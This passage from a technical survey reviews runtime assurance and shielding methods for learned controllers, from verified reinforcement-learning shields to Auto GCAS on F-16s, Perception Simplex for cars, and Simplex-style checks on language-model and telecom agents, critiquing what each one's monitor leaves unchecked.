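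An extended version of the algorithm seeks out such tests. With a probability that the designer sets, it makes the agent take an action that is safe under every remaining candidate and would rule out at least one. Fulton and Platzer prove that if every wrong candidate can be tested safely in every state, the chance that any of them remains tends to zero. Where no safe test exists, a wrong candidate may remain, which limits which actions the agent can take but doesn't endanger it.

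The safety theorem requires one of the original candidates to be accurate. That candidate's monitor never rejects an observation, so the algorithm never discards the candidate, and every action the agent takes is safe under a model that describes the real environment. The theorem also requires that there is always at least one action that all the remaining candidates allow. This condition fails if the car first sees the obstacle at 40 metres, because even full braking isn't safe under the slippery model.

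If no candidate model is accurate, the algorithm can end up allowing every action. On ice that allows braking of only 2, the speed after a tenth of a second is 19.8, which refutes both models. The published program then allows any action that is safe under every remaining candidate. No candidates remain, so every action qualifies, and the agent is as free as in justified speculative control. The same happens if the road is dry at first and becomes slippery a kilometre later, because the algorithm has already discarded the slippery model. However, Fulton and Platzer restore the full set of candidates when the agent moves on to a new subtask. In their example, a car crosses an intersection and then meets a pedestrian who may or may not step onto a crossing. The switch is safe only if every state in which one subtask can end is a safe start for the next.

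### Where the candidates come from

Writing and proving each candidate model by hand would be slow. Fulton and Platzer therefore define a verification-preserving model update, which takes a model and its proof and produces a modified version of each. KeYmaera X proofs are scripts, so a program can edit both the model and the script, then have the prover check the result.

A model's differential equations are assumptions about the world, and the controller's limits follow from those equations and the safety condition. A model update can therefore change the equations to match recorded data and then derive new limits. For instance, if an update adds a disturbance of up to δ to the tank's equation, it also lowers the flow limit by δ and adjusts the proof to match.

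The library has updates that add disturbances in this way, fill in parameters that engineers have measured, replace worst-case bounds with closer approximations, and make a stationary obstacle move in a circle. Another update learns linear equations, a controller and a proof from data alone. Most of this work has to happen at design time, because finding new proofs takes too long while the machine is running.

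In the main experiment, the cruise control car's acceleration was multiplied by an unknown factor that stayed the same within an episode but could change between episodes. Model update learning, which had a set of candidate factors, never crashed in 1,000 training episodes. Justified speculative control crashed 204 times and collected much less reward. The comparison favours model update learning, the newer method, because the true factor was among its candidates. Fulton and Platzer also translated the monitors into Python by hand, so these runs test the idea and not a verified program.

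### Shielding an agent that sees images

Both methods read exact positions and speeds from a simulator, but a robot with a camera has to work them out from images. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) put an object detector between the camera and the shield. They trained it on artificial scenes made by pasting a single picture of each relevant object onto a background. The detector reports the positions of the objects that matter for safety, and the controller monitor checks the agent's action against them. The agent learns from the full image, so nobody has to label the things that only affect its reward.

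If the monitor rejects an action, the system picks one of the safe actions at random. Hunt and colleagues prefer this to always using the same replacement. With a fixed replacement, the forbidden action and its substitute would look identical to the agent, so it would have no reason to stop proposing the forbidden one. They prove that an algorithm that would find the best policy without the monitor finds the best safe policy with it.

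They compared the shielded agent with the same learning algorithm, PPO, without a shield. The table gives medians over at least four runs.

| Task | Reward, unshielded | Reward, shielded | Unsafe actions, unshielded | Unsafe actions, shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect crosses, avoid circles | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Cruise control | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Reach a goal past obstacles | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
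| Clean up messes | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

The cleaning task is designed to reward bad behaviour. When the agent hits an obstacle, the obstacle turns into new messes, and the agent earns reward for cleaning them up. The shield prevents these collisions without changing the reward.

The safety theorem assumes that the detector's error never exceeds a known distance, that the starting state is safe, that a safe action always exists, and that the models of the agent and its surroundings are accurate. Hunt and colleagues call these assumptions mild, but that seems too generous for the one about the detector, a neural network that has no proved error bound and worked here on very simple pictures. If the detector misses an obstacle entirely, adding a margin to the obstacle's position will not help.

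Their shield also has no model monitor, as they note when comparing it with the 2018 method. If an obstacle moves faster than the model allows, or disappears from one image to the next because the detector lost it, the shield keeps approving actions as if the model still held. A model monitor on the reported positions would catch many of these cases.

### Narrowing the unknowns during operation

A list of candidate models works when there are only a few possibilities, but brake strength can have any value in a range, and sensors are noisy. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prove safety once for a whole family of models and let the agent narrow down the family as it drives.

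One of their examples is a train that must stop before a given point. When the driver commands an acceleration u, the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. The shield works with a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ. If the strongest braking command is B, the train is then sure to slow down by at least

(lower bound on θ) · B − (upper bound on φ)

Suppose B is 1 metre per second squared, and the train starts with a lower bound of 0.7 on θ and an upper bound of 0.2 on φ. Its guaranteed braking is 0.5 metres per second squared, so at 30 metres per second it needs 900 metres to stop. If measurements raise the bound on θ to 0.9 and lower the bound on φ to 0.1, the guaranteed braking rises to 0.8 and the stopping distance falls to about 560 metres. The designer has to prove that tighter bounds can never turn a safe state into an unsafe one.

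The bounds are statistical, so each has a small chance of being wrong. If a sensor's noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, a single reading plus 0.48 is an upper bound with a one-in-a-million chance of error. Averaging 100 independent readings shrinks the margin to 0.048. The agent starts with a safety budget, the total chance of error that the designer accepts, and every new bound uses up part of it. When the budget runs out, the shield keeps using the existing bounds.

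The agent can learn when to use the budget and how many readings to combine, but it must decide without seeing their values. Otherwise it could take twenty measurements of the brakes and keep only the most favorable one. For the same reason, it may not reuse a reading in a later cycle.

An unknown, such as the slope of the track, may also vary with position, as long as its effect changes by no more than a known amount per metre. A measurement at one point then bounds the effect nearby, and the bound loosens as the train moves away from that point.

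Feng and colleagues compared their shield with an unshielded agent and with a shield that never updates its bounds. They averaged the results over three training runs.

| Task | Reward, unshielded | Reward, adaptive shield | Reward, fixed shield | Training crashes, unshielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train on irregular tracks, precise sensor | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
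| Train on smoother tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

Neither shield allowed a crash. In the bridge task, the robot has to find out where the bridge is before it can cross a river, and its lamp lights only a small area. With the adaptive shield, it learned to walk to the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank. With the fixed shield, it never learned to cross, because no observation could make the crossing count as safe. Running the adaptive shield took less than 15% of the training time. Of the 32 statements the designers had to prove across all the tasks, 27 needed little or no human help.

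The theorem guarantees that if the real environment belongs to the model family and the noise is as described, the system stays safe forever with a probability of at least 1 minus the budget. For the tasks with a new environment in each episode, the budget was one in ten million per episode, so the total risk over 4,000 episodes was at most 0.04%.

This covers unknown values inside the family, but not an environment outside it. The published algorithm has no model monitor, and its bounds can only get tighter. If a train's brakes fade on a long descent, θ drops below a bound that was correct an hour earlier, and the shield keeps using that bound. A designer who expects fading brakes can write them into the family as an unknown that changes.

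Other researchers apply the same idea to environments with finitely many states, where the probabilities of moving between states are unknown. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a shield that is safe, with high confidence, for every set of probabilities consistent with the data so far. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recomputes the shield as the estimates improve. The first update usually changes the shield so much that the agent in effect faces a new environment. In an aircraft task, the adaptive agent earned slightly more reward by taking slightly more risk. *RECREG* (2026) can also work without a model by learning directly how dangerous each action is, but it then guarantees only that the learning converges.

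*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair* describes a shield that is closer to a model monitor. The shield encodes its assumptions about the environment as logical rules, detects when one fails, and repairs the rules while the system runs.

### A neural network on the highway

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer applied justified speculative control to a neural network trained to drive in a third-party simulator. The network controls a car in a single lane by braking, holding its speed or accelerating. The proof covers trips of any length and allows braking power and reaction time to vary within limits.

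The invariant says that if both cars braked now, they would stop without touching, even if the car in front braked as hard as possible and the network's car only as hard as it is sure to manage. With x for position, v for speed, L for the length of a car, b for the network's guaranteed braking and B for the front car's hardest braking, this is

x + v²/(2b) + L < x_front + v_front²/(2B)

The researchers first had to resolve a mismatch between the specification and the simulator's controls. In the specification, "brake" slows the car down. In the simulator's supplied configuration, it lowered a target speed by 5 metres per second, so a car going at 10 with a target of 20 would speed up to 15. The researchers switched to direct control of the acceleration and trained a new network.

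The simulated cars' motion also differed from the model, so often that an exact model monitor would have turned the shield off in most states. The researchers therefore replaced that monitor with a check that the current state satisfies the invariant. They also had to loosen the check's speed limits, because the simulator sometimes produced speeds below zero or above the maximum.

The change keeps the shield on in the states where the proof can be useful. If the invariant holds and the action passes the controller monitor, the next cycle is safe as long as the cars move as modelled. But the change gives up the evidence that they do. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second with their positions 60 metres apart. Each car is 5 metres long, the model lets both brake at up to 5 metres per second squared, and the network acts every half second. The front car now brakes at 8 metres per second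 squared. Half a second later its speed is 26 metres per second, and the model allows nothing below 27.5, so an exact monitor would raise an alarm. If the network's car braked fully at that moment, it would stop with about 6 metres to spare. But the invariant still holds, and the controller monitor lets the car keep its speed for another half second, after which braking can no longer prevent a collision.

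The exact monitor would help here only if its alarm made the car brake. In justified speculative control, the alarm would leave the decision to the network, and this network brakes badly. In 1,000 test runs where the front car made an emergency stop, the car crashed in 99.6% when the network controlled it alone. With the shield, it never crashed, and the average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5.

A sandbox in the style of VeriPhy, which replaces a rejected action with braking, did equally well on both counts. The shield chooses the allowed action that the network ranks highest, so it held its speed in 6.3% of steps, while the sandbox never did. The researchers describe the crashes as provably avoided. That is true of the model, but the simulator had already been found to behave differently from it, so the absence of crashes in the simulator is an experimental result.

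The controller monitor can also test a network before deployment. A program searches for states where the invariant holds but the network picks an action that the monitor would reject. If there are none, the network needs no shield. For this network, the search took 3.6 hours and found 14,917 regions of such states. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all preventable by braking, and 3,593 crashes when the front car made an emergency stop. The simulated traffic rarely brakes hard, so the network had seldom needed to brake hard itself.

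The researchers then trained a smaller network in traffic where cars often made emergency stops. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs. The search still found 11,059 unsafe regions. Simulations starting in those regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car.

In 221 of these cases the car crashed even when it braked fully from the start, which the proof rules out. This happened because the simulator's time steps were too coarse. If a simulator moves a car by its speed at the start of each step, with ten steps per second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared stops after 41 metres instead of 40. With finer steps these crashes disappeared, while almost all of the network's own crashes remained.

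Prebet, Teuber and Platzer sided with their model in these disagreements because a written specification supported it. They note that such a document may not always exist, and without one, an engineer can't tell from a failed check whether to correct the model or the simulator.

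## What do aircraft, cars and AI agents monitor in practice?

US fighter jets have used the Simplex pattern since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of an F-16 when its pilot, who may have blacked out or become disoriented, is about to fly into the ground. The pilot fills the role of the advanced controller, and an autopilot is the fallback. Such crashes, in which the aircraft still works, account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), an Air Force Research Laboratory note.

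### Ground collision avoidance

Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path the aircraft would fly if it began to recover now, and compares it with a terrain profile built from stored elevation data. When that path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g (five times the force of gravity) until the aircraft is clear of the ground, according to Air Force Reserve Command.

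A small error in the prediction can leave the aircraft much lower than expected. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second with its wings level. In a steady 5-g pull, it loses about 210 metres of height before levelling off. If it manages only 4 g, it loses about 280 metres, so the system needs a margin of 70 metres.

A large safety margin would cover such errors, but it would also make the autopilot interrupt pilots who are flying low on purpose. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) uses the term "nuisance" for interventions that are unnecessary, badly timed or disruptive. To avoid them, Auto GCAS waits until after a human pilot would have pulled up, as *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* mentions changes since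 2010 to the trajectory predictions, recoveries and altitude buffers, meant to protect pilots in more situations and reduce nuisances. Another option is to predict several escape routes, since an aircraft that can still turn away from a ridge doesn't have to pull up yet. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* set out to evaluate versions with three and five predicted paths.

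Auto GCAS checks some of what it relies on. Under the requirements in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), separate monitors look for failures in the supporting subsystems, and Auto GCAS must not start a recovery if they find one. It must also stay inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when the aircraft is flying too slowly. Unlike a car that brakes when in doubt, Auto GCAS does nothing. This makes sense because the pilot is usually competent and an abrupt pull at the wrong moment is dangerous. These checks cover equipment and flight conditions, but none of them compares the recovery the aircraft is flying with the one the computer predicted.

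Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries with no failures in 103 test flights, completed in 2010. Even if those recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1 in 560. In service, the system had saved eight pilots and seven aircraft by 2019, and 13 pilots in 12 aircraft by 2023. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* cites a forecast of nine pilots and 11 aircraft saved over the F-16's remaining service life, which the 2023 count already exceeds.

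Counts of saves leave out needless interventions and crashes that the system failed to prevent, so they show that the system is valuable but not how often its trigger is wrong. Other air forces and services evidently find the record convincing. The US Navy will install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*, and the Israeli news report Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026) says that Lockheed Martin will supply a system of this kind for Israel's F-16s.

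### Blending instead of switching

Auto GCAS takes over all at once. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gradual takeover on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Their software, Guardrails, predicts what would happen if a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, began now. Let h be the smallest margin to any limit along that path, provided the aircraft completes the turn within the prediction. The aircraft then receives the command

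(1 − λ) · (pilot's command) + λ · (backup command), with λ = e^(−β·max(0, h))

where β sets how sharply the backup takes over. Far from every limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. When no margin is left, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. Singletary and colleagues prove that the modelled aircraft never leaves the region from which the backup is safe.

In September 2024 they flew 14 test points over five flights, with pilots who deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. They write that Guardrails kept to the limits in all tests, but their measurements show small exceptions. With a limit of 4 g, the measured force went over by a fraction of a g. In their model, the force approaches the commanded value without passing it, so capping the command should have kept the force within the limit. The overshoot was therefore a departure from the model,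 though it did no harm. A monitor that compared the measured response with the predicted one would have detected it, but Guardrails compares only the predicted path with the limits.

The model also leaves out wind. At 200 metres per second and a bank angle of 60 degrees, an aircraft flying straight at a boundary keeps approaching it for about 18 seconds after the turn begins. In that time, a wind of 20 metres per second towards the boundary would carry it roughly 370 metres past the predicted path, so it could cross the boundary unless the designers add a margin.

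### A contract for the model, and a standard

The Air Force Research Laboratory has funded a design that would check the model directly. In its three-year runtime assurance programme, the engineering company Barron Associates gave every part of an unmanned aircraft a contract that states what the part assumes and what it guarantees, and the runtime monitor checks these contracts. One part's contract assumes a suitable environment and valid inputs, and guarantees "Dynamic model valid". If the monitor could test that guarantee in flight, it would serve as a model monitor.

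The programme's 2014 poster names the guarantee but gives no formula for testing it and no flight results. The contracts become vaguer at higher levels of control. They require the flight controls to keep the aircraft stable and the guidance system to keep it in safe airspace, but the contract for mission planning reads "TBD" (to be determined). It is much harder to specify what a good mission plan guarantees than to specify stability.

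ASTM F3269, a standard from ASTM International, covers runtime assurance, a general term for designs like Simplex. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* describes the 2021 edition and its predecessor as the first recommendations for certifying runtime assurance. The standard is guidance for designers and has no flight record. The best evidence for runtime assurance comes from Auto GCAS, but that system contains no machine learning, so its record is weak evidence of how well a monitor can contain a learned controller.

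### Cars that miss obstacles

For cars, perception may be the learned component that most needs a backup. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examined four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In three, the software did not detect a truck, a trailer or a crash cushion in the car's path. In the fourth, it kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring them.

Their design adds a second obstacle detector that applies simple geometry to data from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. Each beam hits the scene slightly higher than the one below it. If the slope between neighbouring points changes by more than 10 degrees, the detector counts the upper point as part of an obstacle, without identifying the object. The car brakes if this detector finds something that the neural network missed and that the car could hit before it can stop.

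Because the geometry is simple, Bansal and colleagues could prove how tall an obstacle must be for the detector to find it at a given distance. This gives a safe top speed. If detection is certain within D metres, after subtracting any safety margin, and the car brakes at a after a delay of L seconds, it can avoid a stationary obstacle up to

v = √(a²L² + 2aD) − aL

In the simulation, a is 7.5 metres per second squared, L is 0.01 seconds and the obstacle is 0.75 metres tall, which gives a speed of 17.7 metres per second. Solving for D from that speed gives only 21 metres, although the lidar has a range of 100 metres.

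The proof assumes that every beam that hits something solid returns a signal, which isn't true in fog, smoke and heavy dust. Bansal and colleagues give a rule of thumb that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. With a range of 10 metres, the safe speed falls to about 12 metres per second, and with 1 metre it falls to under 4. But the car has to detect the haze first, and they leave that to other work. If the lidar's range drops to 10 metres and the car doesn't detect this and keeps driving at 17.7 metres per second, it would hit a stationary obstacle at about 13 metres per second.

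The researchers tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. Of 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, an automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the detector had split in two, which left no misses. This is strong evidence for clear weather, but weaker than 7,565 separate obstacles would provide, because the same objects appear in many consecutive frames. The test did not count false alarms.

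In 2,400 simulated runs, a car approached a stationary vehicle at 5 to 40 metres per second from 10 to 100 metres away. The car used its normal driving software in some runs and braked from the start in others. In the rest, the researchers removed the stationary vehicle from the neural network's output. Below the safe speed, these runs ended just like those in which the car braked from the start, but above it they ended in more collisions. In a separate drive past an obstacle in the next lane, brief false detections caused some extra braking but hardly changed the car's speed.

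### Fewer needless stops

*Synergistic Simplex*, by several of the same researchers, gives more attention to false alarms. In Perception Simplex, an obstacle in the next lane can trigger an emergency stop. The newer design lets the safety layer use the neural network's lane boundaries. The car brakes for a missed obstacle in its own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores any others.

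The researchers tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, in clear daylight with no other traffic. To imitate a missed obstacle, they replayed commands recorded on an empty road. Each design drove ten times in each situation:

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
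| *Synergistic Simplex* | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Perception Simplex stopped needlessly in nine runs and the newer design in three. Neither completed a route with an obstacle in the car's lane, because each test ended once the car stopped. In another simulator, nuPlan, the safety layer sent the missed obstacle's position to a planner that could change lanes, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

The paper allows the safety layer to use learned information only if it neither feeds the network's obstacle detector nor depends on it. This condition doesn't rule out shared faults. In the experiment, one network produces both the lanes and the obstacles from the same camera and lidar data, so a single fault could affect both. When both are wrong, Perception Simplex fails with probability p, the chance that the lane error by itself causes a failure. The newer design fails with probability p + qr −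 pqr, where q is the chance that the missed obstacle by itself causes a failure and r is the chance that the lane error misleads the safety layer. With p = 0.2, q = 0.9 and r = 0.5, the chance of failure rises from 20% to 56%, although the paper describes the added risk as marginal.

The proof also assumes that obstacles are stationary, sensors work and lane boundaries are correct. Nothing in the design checks these assumptions while the car drives.

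### Commands that are safe but wrong

A car can avoid every collision and still fail its mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes a monitor that checks each high-level command for both safety and compatibility with the mission. The monitor simulates the command several steps ahead and rejects it if the car would come too close to a collision or the road's edge, enter a restricted zone, or become unable to reach its checkpoints and goal on the remaining fuel. A fallback then slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

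They injected faulty commands into a highway simulator, with 108 runs per method:

| Method | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Runs entering a restricted zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Simplex for driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Mission monitor without prediction | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Mission monitor with prediction | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The third row shows that detection helps little if it comes too late. The same is true when the predicting monitor looks only one step ahead. It detected 97% of future mission failures, but only 52% of missions were completed. When it looked four steps ahead, it detected 86% of failures, and 72% of missions were completed. In all 30 failed runs with the monitor, the fallback had taken over but couldn't save the mission.

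On runs without injected faults, the monitor wrongly rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, depending on how far ahead it predicted. The average numbers of completed missions and fallbacks are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only six runs per setting, so the false-alarm rate is very uncertain. The monitor starts each prediction from the car's current state without checking whether its previous prediction came true.

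### Agents that use engineering tools

Some designers put a Simplex-style check between a language model and the software tools it operates. In GURU, a system by the company MSBAI, learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks them against hard limits, and a validated physics program makes the final decision. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) compares the learned models to the advanced controller, the rules engine to the decision module and the physics program to the verified fallback. The language model only translates what the user wants into a formal language and helps people review the evidence.

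Parts of GURU have test results. In airflow simulations of aircraft shapes new to it, the share of runs that reached a stable solution rose from under 1% to 74% over 100 cases. Its success rate at operating ParaView, a program for displaying scientific data, rose from 55% to 75% after the developers added specialised components and a searchable store of knowledge. These figures don't measure how many harmful actions the rules engine stopped. Several parts of the design for controlling a nuclear microreactor are still research targets.

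GURU's engineering tasks suit this pattern because a trusted program can solve the equations that govern air and satellites. A failed simulation also does no damage, and the system can start again, as in Sha's sorting example.

### When no equation describes the surroundings

*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) covers a harder case, telecom networks in which many AI controllers, possibly including language-model agents, adjust the same equipment. One controller may use more resources to speed up traffic while another switches resources off to save energy, and these decisions can be harmful together even if each is reasonable by itself.

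Suppose an agent may switch off a mobile base station at night if three neighbouring stations stay on. Software can enforce this rule every time, but unlike the water tank's limit on inflow, the rule comes with no proof that following it is safe. Three stations may not be enough if a stadium empties ten minutes later, and no differential equation bounds how fast demand can grow.

Without such an equation, the monitor cannot calculate how long it can wait before the fallback must act. It also cannot precisely recognise a departure, because any change in demand is possible. Accepted steps together prove that the tank is safe, but without a proved invariant for the network, a thousand accepted actions show only that the agent obeyed the rule each time. Nobody has proved that the fallback of switching the station back on will restore service in time, either.

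Belter and Głąbowski propose recording the assumptions behind each decision, such as the expected traffic, and watching for changes that make them false. In the example, the agent would have to reconsider as soon as traffic exceeded the level it had assumed. This resembles a model monitor, but it covers only recorded assumptions. Belter and Głąbowski present an initial architecture and formal model, and list experimental evaluation as an open challenge.

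Language models might help to write down more of those assumptions, which is one aim of *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from October 2026. Foundation models, which include language models, are large models trained on broad data. Under the agenda, they would draft descriptions of a system's surroundings, contracts between its parts, and candidate specifications, from which other tools would build monitors. Independent tools would check that each draft is consistent, can be traced to a requirement and matches recorded behaviour. A perception component whose assumptions fail would have to report "unknown" instead of a confident guess, and a Simplex layer would run underneath.

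Such checks can catch a contradictory specification, but a consistent one may still leave out the staircase or the stadium. The agenda reports no experiment measuring how often the drafts would be complete. Even if the drafts are often incomplete, a language model could be useful, because it is easier for an engineer to judge a suggested hazard than to think of every hazard unaided.

### Checking the boundary but not the model

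The systems that have been through flight or driving tests mostly monitor a safety boundary. Like a standard Simplex decision module, they compare a prediction with a limit. They use new measurements to correct the starting point of each prediction, but not to correct the model that produces it.

Direct checks on the model appear mainly in designs without published tests, such as the Air Force contract and the telecom proposal. Among systems that have been built, GURU comes closest. It compares its forecasts with later observations and treats a large gap as a sign of trouble. However, the forecasts come from a learned model, so a small gap does not show that any safety proof applies to the real system. These cases are too few to show how common model monitoring is across industry.

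Engineers correct these models between flights rather than during them. Auto GCAS has to record data about every activation, and the changes that Edwards Air Force Base describes include better trajectory predictions. The same records could help engineers build a model monitor, because the differences between predicted and actual recoveries would show how much tolerance the monitor needs to avoid nuisance alarms.
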